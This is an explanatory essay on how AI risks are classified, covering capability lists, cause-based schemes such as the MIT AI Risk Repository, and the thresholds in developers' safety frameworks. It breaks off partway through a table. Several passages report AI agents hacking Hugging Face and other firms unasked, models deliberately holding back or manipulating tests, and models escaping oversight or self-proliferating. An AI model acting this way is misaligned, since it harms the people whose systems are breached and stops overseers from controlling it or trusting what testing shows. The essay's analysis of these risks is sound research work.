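# Sorting AI Risks by Dangerous Capability and by Cause

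## Three ways to sort AI risks

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine to an attack on a power grid. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have drawn up many lists of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, an online database, gathers more than 1,700 entries from 74 earlier frameworks and classifications. Many of the entries overlap, partly because people who classify AI risks start from different questions. Some ask when the harm will come. Others ask what causes it, such as a criminal, a careless developer or a fault in the system itself. Still others ask which ability of the AI model the harm depends on, such as skill at hacking or knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Sorting by ability now shapes the safety policies of the leading AI developers and part of the European Union's rules.

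### Hazard, harm and risk

A wet floor is a hazard, a broken hip from slipping on it is a harm, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to slip and how badly the fall would hurt them. AI researchers use the words in much the same way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates "AI incidents", in which harm has occurred, from "AI hazards", in which harm is still only possible.

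*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, calls capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". (The paper also uses "hazard" for the capability itself, which the definition in terms of events and activities does not strictly allow.) Whether a model that can find software flaws leads to an emptied bank account also depends on whether an attacker wants the money and how good the bank's defences are. One method the paper describes breaks such a scenario into how often someone tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attack a bank ten times a year, succeed one time in ten and steal €2 million each time they succeed. The expected loss is €2 million a year. That loss doubles if a model raises the success rate to one in five,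 or if it lets twice as many people try at the same success rate. A test of the model's hacking skill mainly helps estimate the success rate.

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) distinguishes identifying hazards from analysing how likely and how severe they are. A list of categories is part of identification, which comes first. Assessors use the list to decide where to look, so they may never analyse a hazard that has no category.

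### Near-term and long-term

For years, researchers commonly divided AI risks by time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed how they did this. "Near-term" issues included data privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes. "Long-term" issues were mostly those of far more advanced systems, up to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match people at almost any mental task. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, divided the people concerned into "presentists" and "futurists". Relations between the two groups were poor. Presentists called the futurists' worries an overblown distraction, while some futurists thought their own problems were far more important than any near-term issue. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, saw only a "fuzzy split" and warned that the perception of a split could become self-fulfilling.

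The split between near-term and long-term risks works poorly because a single system can raise both kinds of worry. An algorithm that screens loan applicants may treat some of them unfairly today and, if most lenders adopt it, entrench an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels conflate four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. They thought researchers had neglected the distant effects of today's systems because these fall between the two camps. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) addresses this gap, arguing that existing AI can shift power among states, technology companies and the public, and so affect humanity's long-run survival. The near-term label is also misleading because, as *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) points out,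 bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future.

Research on AI risk is still divided between AI ethics, which has mostly studied injustice and tangible harms, and AI safety, which has mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. The model rated 95.4% as disengaged. A paper gets the lowest score if it never addresses the other field, so much of that figure may reflect ordinary specialisation. Even so, someone who draws up a list of risks from one literature will seldom come across the concerns of the other.

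### Capability domains and harm domains

A capability domain is a field of activity, such as biology or hacking, in which a model's ability could enable severe harm. A harm domain is the area of life in which people are harmed, such as privacy, health or employment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a typical list of capabilities to test for: cyber skills; chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; AI research and development; and autonomy. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide to the choices facing lawmakers, instead lists six categories of harm: false information, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm.

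People confuse the two partly because words like "security" and "manipulation" appear in both. But one capability, hacking, can damage privacy if the target holds patient records, health if the attack shuts down a hospital's equipment, and livelihoods if it empties a payroll account. A model can also damage privacy without hacking, by repeating personal details it memorised in training.

Published lists of AI risks mix different ways of sorting. Most of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's 24 subdomains name a kind of damage or failure, but one, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", is itself a short list of capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets out to group risks by their impact, but of its five groups, "misuse and criminal risks" names a cause and "catastrophic and existential risks" names a degree of severity. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset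 of AI incidents drawn from news reports, separates cause from domain by giving each incident one tag for its cause and one or more for its domain. These separate tags would be redundant if either could be inferred from the other.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A locksmith's ability to open most of the front doors in town is a capability. Her habit of opening them only with the owner's permission is a propensity. Her tools are an affordance, something in her situation that makes an action possible, and if she leaves them at home she can't open the doors. A burglary requires the skill, the inclination and the tools.

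In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues apply the same distinctions to AI. A model may have learned to browse the web but be unable to do so because nobody has connected it to the internet. Some chatbots can write harmful text but usually refuse to, and they produce it when a user finds a wording that gets around the refusal. Affordances include tools, permissions, the number of people who can reach the system, and the form in which its developer releases it. They can also extend what a system can do. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to find an online calculator. Testing a model without internet access will therefore understate what it could do with access.

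Papers differ on what they call an affordance and what they call a capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts permission to run code as an affordance, while *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which deals with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), counts running code as a capability. Treating tools and permissions as affordances seems better, since an operator can quickly take them away but can't quickly remove what a model has learned.

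The three also call for different kinds of evidence. To find out how good the locksmith is, one hands her a difficult lock. To learn her habits one would have to watch her for months, preferably including times when she thinks nobody is looking, and to check her affordances one looks in the bag. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put part of this difference into mathematics. In a standard model of testing, the chance of success at a task is

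P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ mark the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle offer pays the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but someone too timid or too reckless won't choose it.

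Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on six families of language models, which they had pushed towards or away from four tendencies. They found that propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild, such as caution about risk or a preference for red over blue. The experiments did not test whether the method would catch a tendency that a model conceals, which is a much harder question.

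### Four cases in a grid

With these terms in place, it is easy to see that the cause of a harm and the ability behind it are separate matters.

| Case | Cause | Ability involved | Harm domain | Place on a typical capability list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a bank | A person, on purpose | Hacking | Money | Cyber |
| A model breaks into a system unasked | The model, against its operator's wishes | Hacking | Depends on the system | Cyber, perhaps autonomy |
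| A hiring tool marks down women | Skewed data or design, with no one intending it | Routine ranking of applicants | Employment | None |
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine | An error by the model | Too little medical skill | Health | None |

The bank robbery and the unasked break-in use the same ability but have different causes, so they need different remedies. A developer can guard against the criminal by watching for suspicious accounts, and the bank can repair its software. To prevent the unasked break-in, the developer has to change what the model tends to do or restrict its permissions. Such break-ins have already happened. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on expected investigations over agents that hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms.

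Risks with the same cause can also require different abilities. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Both the unasked break-in and the wrong dose fit that definition, but the break-in takes considerable hacking skill and the wrong dose takes none. So neither the cause nor the ability logically determines the other, though some combinations may still be more common in real incidents.

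The causes of the hiring tool's bias and the wrong dose are easy to describe, but most capability lists have no place for either, for different reasons. The hiring tool's fault lies in its propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give almost the same example, a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but tends to favour one gender or age group. The wrong dose comes from too little ability, whereas capability lists are designed to catch too much. More medical knowledge would make the chatbot safer for the patient, although a weapons expert would worry more if it also knew more about pathogens.

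Defenders of capability lists can reply that the omission is deliberate. Sharkey and colleagues say that their framework concerns extreme risks rather than smaller-scale ones such as bias. Bengio and colleagues, who group risks by cause, also narrowed their scope. Their 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but in 2026 they focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody does cover the rest. But sorting by cause does not guarantee breadth, since the hiring tool dropped out of a cause-based scheme as well.

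### What "measurable" means

The usual argument for sorting by capability is that capabilities can be measured. Here, a category of risk counts as measurable if someone has specified a quantity, there is a procedure for finding it, and different people who apply the procedure get roughly the same answer.

Much official-sounding language about AI risk does not specify a quantity. Jackson and colleagues single out "meaningful uplift", a phrase used in discussions of AI and biological weapons. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use, and "meaningful" does not specify how much better. California's law on frontier AI does set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but an assessor still needs a way to estimate how much a given model would contribute to such an event, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus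 on how to do that. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, provide both a number and a procedure, but the number mostly shows whether a model has an ability and gives little indication of how likely or how damaging the use of that ability would be. Results may also be hard to compare if two teams model the same attack with differently structured risk models.

The near-term/long-term split does badly by this standard. Prunkl and Whittlestone found one author who defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is, so two careful readers could classify the same risk differently. The biased hiring tool does rather well, because an auditor can measure the gap between the shares of equally qualified men and women whom the tool shortlists. A second auditor with the same records and the same test of qualification should get the same figure.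 One weakness of such scores, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, is that they change with the mix of situations in the test. Even so, hiring bias, which is missing from most capability lists, can be easier to measure than several of the risks on them.

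## Taxonomies that sort risks by cause

Cause-based taxonomies sort risks by who or what causes the harm, whether anyone intended it, and at what stage it arises. For example, if an auditor finds that a hiring tool shortlists men at a higher rate than women, the employer will want to know why. Someone may have designed the tool to favour men, or trained it on past decisions without noticing that those decisions favoured men.

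### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) is an early scheme of this kind. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by stage. The cause may be external (a deliberate act, a mistake, or something in the system's surroundings) or internal, when the system modifies itself. The danger may arise before deployment, when people start using the system, or after it. Four causes and two stages make eight pathways, and Yampolskiy gave examples of each.

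| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier, or an insider sabotages the code | A hacker flips one sign, and a system for curing cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI from a signal from outer space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the system's memory |
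| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

The table gives cosmic rays as much space as robot soldiers. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that Yampolskiy wanted to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely it was or how much damage it might do. Yampolskiy argued separately that deliberate design is the most dangerous path, because a malicious designer can build in all the other faults as well, but the table does not show this.

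The boundaries between categories are also not always clear. A bug that a programmer introduces before release may do no harm until afterwards, and Yampolskiy lists bugs under both stages. He also lists the case of IBM's Watson among the internal causes, although the question-answering system picked up swearing from bad data.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

A simpler division separated misuse, where a person does harm with an AI system, from accidents, where the system fails. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They discussed an apparent technical accident in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Engineers had disabled the car's emergency braking to make it drive less erratically. The project was under pressure to show progress at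 the time, and replacing the engineers would not have changed that.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a third class, structure. A structural risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without a single culprit or failure. Competition can make people build AI less carefully, as at Uber, and AI can in turn change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, AI that made hidden missiles easier to find could tempt a nuclear power to strike first, even if the AI worked perfectly and nobody misused it.

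Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, similarly complained that most research on societal-scale risks dealt with a single advanced system whose goals had gone wrong. They divide these risks by accountability, using a decision tree with three questions: whose actions lead to the risk, whether the actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. The tree has six types. The first, "diffusion of responsibility", covers risks with so many creators that nobody is uniquely accountable, and it comes close to structural risk. The next two cover accountable creators who meant no harm, but whose AI had either a far bigger effect than expected, as when a prototype leaks from a laboratory, or a worse one. The other three are harms that a company knowingly tolerates for profit or influence, attacks by criminals, and attacks by states. The tree places every risk in exactly one type, so a risk that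 involves both careless competition and a criminal is classified by whichever relevant question comes first.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside name four sources of catastrophe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023): malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks such as a poor safety culture, and rogue AIs that escape human control. These correspond quite closely to Yampolskiy's four causes. The main difference is that the "environment" now consists of competing companies and armies instead of cosmic rays.

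The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content such as scams and blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions comprise unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The headings within malicious use are mostly capability domains, such as cyberattacks, but a break-in that an AI system carries out without being asked belongs under malfunctions.

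*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses three classes: misuse, misalignment (a system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted) and systemic risks. It treats races between developers as an "amplifier" that makes every class worse, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat a race as a source of catastrophe in its own right. It also treats accidents as an amplifier, so a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine does not clearly fit any of the three classes. A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), avoids this problem by listing accidents separately from misuse, loss of control and systemic risks. China's national governance framework instead separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application.

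"Systemic" in these lists means roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by "structural". The EU's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so "structural" is the safer word for harms that have no single culprit.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, set out to gather all such lists into one database. Their searches and first round of questions to experts turned up 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using a machine-learning tool that put the documents most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945, when the tool was no longer finding anything relevant. The team assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested another 122, and the team kept 31 of those, for a total of 74. All 74 propose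 a broad classification of AI risks. The team excluded documents on a single sector, place or kind of risk, and anything not in English.

The team copied every category and subcategory from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording where possible, for a total of 1,725 entries. A "risk" in the repository is therefore a category or subcategory from one of the documents. For example, "privacy risks" can count as one entry and its subcategory, the leaking of sensitive information, as another.

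The team first used Yampolskiy's matrix to sort the entries by cause, but soon had to rebuild it. An earlier and longer version of the paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, describes the changes. Coders found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". A reviewer then objected that people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors, so the team changed "actor" to "entity". The team also moved Yampolskiy's "environment" into "other". Three codes remained, and each entry gets exactly one value for each.

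| Code | What the coder decides | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

(Rounding takes the first row to 101%.)

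The team could code only 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) in this way. Of the other 245, 136 gave too little information about entity, intent or timing, and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk. One discarded heading, "governance - regulation", came with no explanation of how regulation would do harm. Others, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", were too broad. Together, the uncoded entries and those with "other" as their entity make up almost a third of the database, and the team attributed none of them to a person or an AI system.

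The shares depend on which documents the repository includes and how they describe risks, so they don't measure how much AI systems or humans are to blame. When the repository opened in August 2024, coders had attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, which ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* summed up as "it's the machine's fault". The gap has since shrunk to four percentage points because the team added 31 documents that described risks differently. Documents that list more risks also have more effect on the shares. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the first 43 frameworks supplied about 770 entries, while nine added in April 2025 supplied about 600, more than three times as many per framework.

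Slattery and colleagues found they could not merge lists of causes with lists of harms, so they built a second classification, the domain taxonomy, which groups the 24 subdomains under seven domains. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities is at the same level as those for fraud and environmental harm. In the April 2025 data reported in the longer paper, a quarter of the documents mentioned this subdomain, and 4% of the entries fell under it.

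Coders named AI as the responsible entity in 91% of entries in the dangerous capabilities subdomain, but named humans in 76% of entries in the subdomain of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The first figure is odd because, by the team's own definition, dangerous capabilities can lead to harm through malicious people as well as through misaligned or faulty systems. The same hacking skill can end up in either subdomain, depending on whether the original author was writing about the attacker or the model.

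### Coding one risk

Suppose an entry describes a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, an example that Slattery and colleagues use. The coder first confirms that this is a risk, meaning the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. The coder then labels the entity "human" because a person decided to have the text written, even though the model composed it. The intent is "intentional" because that person wanted false stories, and the timing is "post-deployment" because the model was already in use. In Yampolskiy's table, the same case belongs under "on purpose" and "after deployment".

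The coder then has to pick a single subdomain. Fake news fits better in "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", under malicious actors, than in "false or misleading information", under misinformation, because the team reserves the latter for systems that mislead people inadvertently.

Bias is harder to code because the result depends on the source's wording. In their trials, the coders treated bias as intentional if the source described someone designing it into a system, and as unintentional if the source blamed incomplete training data. A statement that only says AI may be unfair to some groups could mean either, and such statements are coded as "other" in the final scheme. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that some authors probably hold developers responsible for bias but write "the model generates...", so the coders had to record AI as the entity. The coders recorded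 AI for 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination and humans for 15%, but some of that 70% reflects how people write about software.

### Responsibility and points of intervention

Grey and Segerie say they sort risks by "causal responsibility to understand intervention points". Identifying a cause has these two main uses, showing who is responsible and where to intervene. In the fake news example, the propagandist is the person to pursue. The remedy also depends on the cause, as it did with the bank robbery and the unasked break-in. Cleaning up the training data would not stop the propagandist, but it could help with a hiring tool that learned from biased decisions.

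Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could meet human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. This looks too neat, since they point out in the longer version of their paper that many risks are "presented as being about AI" although somebody has to design, govern or use the system differently to reduce them. The entity code therefore doesn't determine who should act, let alone who is legally liable.

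Sorting risks by cause makes it possible to count what a body of literature has neglected. For instance, only 13% of the coded entries concern the time before deployment, and Slattery and colleagues worry that this could hide threats from development itself. Coders need only a description of a risk, so they can also apply the scheme to risks that nobody has yet observed. The scheme works for real events too, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes automatically generated codes from it.

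The reliability of the counts is uncertain. A single reviewer coded each entry, discussing some with the team, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The team reports 91% agreement between two reviewers on a sample of 23 articles, but the reviewers were deciding which articles to include, which is easier than deciding what causes a risk.

### Harms with several causes

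The main objection to sorting by cause is that most serious harms have more than one. In the Uber crash, the software failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, the engineers had disabled the emergency braking, and the safety driver was not watching the road. If a coder may enter only one entity, they have to leave out some of these causes or choose "other".

Sometimes a system causes harm even though no single part has failed. Slattery and colleagues describe work on driving models that had learned either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. When the models shared a road, they blocked it in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear a path. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so it makes little sense to ask which model caused the obstruction.

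Yampolskiy conceded that most of the dangers could fit several categories, but put each one where it was most likely to occur. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine several causes, and they defend their classes as an aid to explanation. Slattery and colleagues reply that "other" exists for such cases. They have widened its definition to expressly include harms that arise from the interaction of people and AI. They add that the 74 documents seldom described such interactions in detail, so the coders had little to record.

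Giving each risk a single cause code works well enough for a catalogue, just as readers can find a history of medicine whether it is shelved under history or medicine. It is less useful for deciding where to intervene, because a harm that needs several causes can be prevented in several ways. If a distracted driver in a car with faulty brakes kills a pedestrian, either working brakes or an attentive driver might have prevented the death. A single code shows only one of these opportunities, and the code "Other" shows none.

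This problem is worst for structural risks. In the April 2025 data, coders named humans as the entity in 68% of the entries on competition between developers or states. They coded 42% of these entries as intentional and 42% as unintentional. The numbers are small, since these entries make up only about 1% of the database, but the split makes sense. Each company in a race deliberately releases its product early, but none intends the general decline in safety that follows, so neither "intentional" nor "unintentional" fits the risk.

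One remedy is to give a harm a separate tag for each contributing cause, although the shares would then add up to more than 100%. Another is to describe the whole chain of events. Chin (2025), one of the nine frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, including intent and entity, and models the specific pathways that could lead to them. This takes far more work per risk than choosing three codes. Chin applied the method to six risks.

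### Severity and closeness to harm

A complete and accurate set of causes would still not show which risks matter most. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries in the April 2025 data and competition between developers for 1%, but that does not make toxic content eight times as important. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood or severity, and the MIT team has turned to an expert survey to assess them. Grey and Segerie treat severity as a second dimension, independent of cause. Their scale runs from harm to individuals or a local community, through catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential threats from which humanity could never recover.

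The entries also mix possible sources of harm, such as a poorly trained model, with harms themselves, such as a death in a hospital. The MIT database does not label which entries are which, a limitation that Slattery and colleagues acknowledge.

A risk's causal codes stay the same as the technology improves. A propagandist's use of a language model is coded "human, intentional, post-deployment" whether the model writes a few clumsy paragraphs or runs thousands of convincing accounts at once. To learn whether a new model makes the harm more likely, a regulator has to examine what the model can do.

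## How a capability becomes a category of risk

A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, from summarising contracts to finding flaws in software, and nobody has time to test them all for danger. Developers who sort risks by capability have to choose a few abilities to watch and decide what level of each is too dangerous.

### An early list

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities a few months before Anthropic published its first safety framework. They are hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, building AI systems, situational awareness (including telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation (including escaping onto other computers and earning money to run more AI systems). Most of these would help an attacker, and a few,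 such as situational awareness, would help a model evade human oversight. The list leaves out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although an attack may well need them too.

The paper also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' wishes. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the rule makes this assumption, testers don't need to predict at this stage whether a person or the model itself would cause the harm. One test of hacking skill covers both a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank and a model that breaks into a system unasked.

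Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. They expected propensities to be harder to test, because the tests have to show that a model behaves well across a wide range of settings. They left out risks from models that are bad at an important task, such as working out the dose of a medicine, because they thought ordinary tests of accuracy were more relevant. They also excluded structural risks, because these depend so heavily on factors outside the model.

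### From a threat to a threshold

Once hacking is on the list, developers still need to work out how good at it a model can safely be. They do this through threat modelling, which means describing who might do severe harm with a model, and how. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as learning which capabilities can serve as a proxy for increased real-world risk.

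The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the steps. The actor is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The pathway is everything the team would have to do, from designing the weapon to using it. Anthropic judges that the bottleneck, where such a team would normally get stuck, is expertise, because the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The ability to stand in for such a specialist would remove the bottleneck. A model reaches the threshold if the team could complete the whole pathway with its help, but would otherwise have had to recruit a specialist.

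The threshold depends on the actor. Anthropic and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both have a separate threshold for people with only a basic technical background. These people lack much more than the knowledge that only a few specialists have, but they can also do great damage with weapons that have already been invented.

Looking for a bottleneck makes sense because an attacker has to get through every stage. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the biological pathway as a chain that runs from genetic data through laboratory work to release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five stages, and that a group has a 50% chance of getting through each of the first four but only a 1% chance at the fifth. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,600. A model that made success at one of the first four stages certain would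 only double that chance, while one that raised the fifth to 50% would multiply it by 50, to 1 in 32. A test of general helpfulness could miss this difference.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each level as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause harm in that way. The minimal set can leave out skills that attackers already have. Suppose a ransom attack on a hospital requires finding a flaw in its software, writing a program to exploit it, and laundering the money. If criminal gangs already launder money well, the model needs only the first two skills. A developer who required all three before raising the alarm would clear a model that was already dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a missing ability can come from the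 user, hired workers or another AI system.

The last step is to turn the description into a test score. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Choosing the scores takes judgement because the descriptions are vague. OpenAI's threshold for weapons, for instance, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which has the same weakness Jackson and colleagues found in "meaningful uplift".

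### The arithmetic of added harm

The reasoning behind a threshold can be written as a short formula:

added expected harm = N × q × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

Here N is the number of people or groups who could attempt an attack, q is the chance that each of them tries in a given year, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with existing tools, p₁ is the chance that it succeeds with the model, and D is the damage from one success. The term in brackets is the model's uplift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has a more detailed version in which the chance of success also depends on how long the attacker spends on the attempt.

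The following numbers, for attacks on hospital computers, are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model, attempts unchanged | With the model, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to attack (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each tries in a year (q) | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Damage per success (D) | €50 million | €50 million | €50 million |
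| Expected harm per year | €10 million | €60 million | €150 million |

If the number of attempts stays the same, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × €50 million, or €50 million a year of added harm. But a tool that makes an attack easier may also lead more groups to try. In the last column, the added harm is €140 million, and the formula leaves out €90 million of it because it holds q fixed.

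The new attackers may also be less competent than the old ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, therefore gives the additional attempts a separate success rate. For the most sophisticated intrusions, it sets this rate below that of the existing attackers, on the grounds that AI draws in less skilled people, most of whom fail. It also warns that the volume of attacks may depend on what AI can do instead of on how many attackers there are. In that case, N would no longer limit the harm much.

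The formula also shows that a model's threshold depends on conditions outside the model. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most €20 million of added harm a year. With 20 attempts a year, as in the middle column, that limit allows the success rate to rise from 1% to 3%. If 50 groups a year would attack even without the model, the limit allows a rise to only 1.8%. So a threshold that was reasonable when a developer wrote it can become too lax because more people want to attack hospitals, even if the model has not changed.

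Tests of the model help to estimate p₁, but p₀ can be just as hard to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that uncertain data and unwritten laboratory know-how make it difficult to set credible baselines in biology. Without a baseline, a high score on a biology test does not show how much the model adds.

### The inability argument

If a model does not change attackers' chance of success or encourage more people to try, it adds no harm, no matter how many attackers there are or how much damage they could do. This is the basis of the inability argument, which holds that a model without the dangerous ability poses an acceptable risk. Google uses this argument to deem a model acceptable for development and deployment if it reaches none of Google's capability levels, "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

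A developer who can show that its model lacks a dangerous capability doesn't have to estimate how many terrorists there are, study the model's propensities or prove that its safeguards work. For years, developers could rely on this argument. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "until now" its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

However, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability. Hacking into a test system once shows that a model can hack, but a hundred failures may reflect either a lack of skill or poor testing. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It tries to get closer to the model's full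 ability by testing versions that rarely refuse requests and giving them the best available tools. This helps against poor testing, but a model might also hold back on purpose. Anthropic concedes that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Even a perfect test only rules out the pathways that someone has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues expected this to be a particular problem with highly capable models, which could find pathways that no human had considered. They also noted that a model might later gain abilities by using other models as tools, so a finding that was correct when it was made can go out of date.

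A developer that underestimates a model can leave out safeguards that would have limited the damage. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It would be safer to require some monitoring even of models that developers believe to be incapable, at least while they are still learning what a new model can do.

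The argument also no longer works once a model crosses the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer argue that such a model is unable to do severe harm. It has to argue that the model won't, or that someone would stop it, which requires evidence about propensities and affordances. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used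 in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

### Listing what is easy to test

Threat modelling should run from the harm to the ability and only then to the test. In practice, the availability of a test influences which abilities get on the list in the first place. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

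| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
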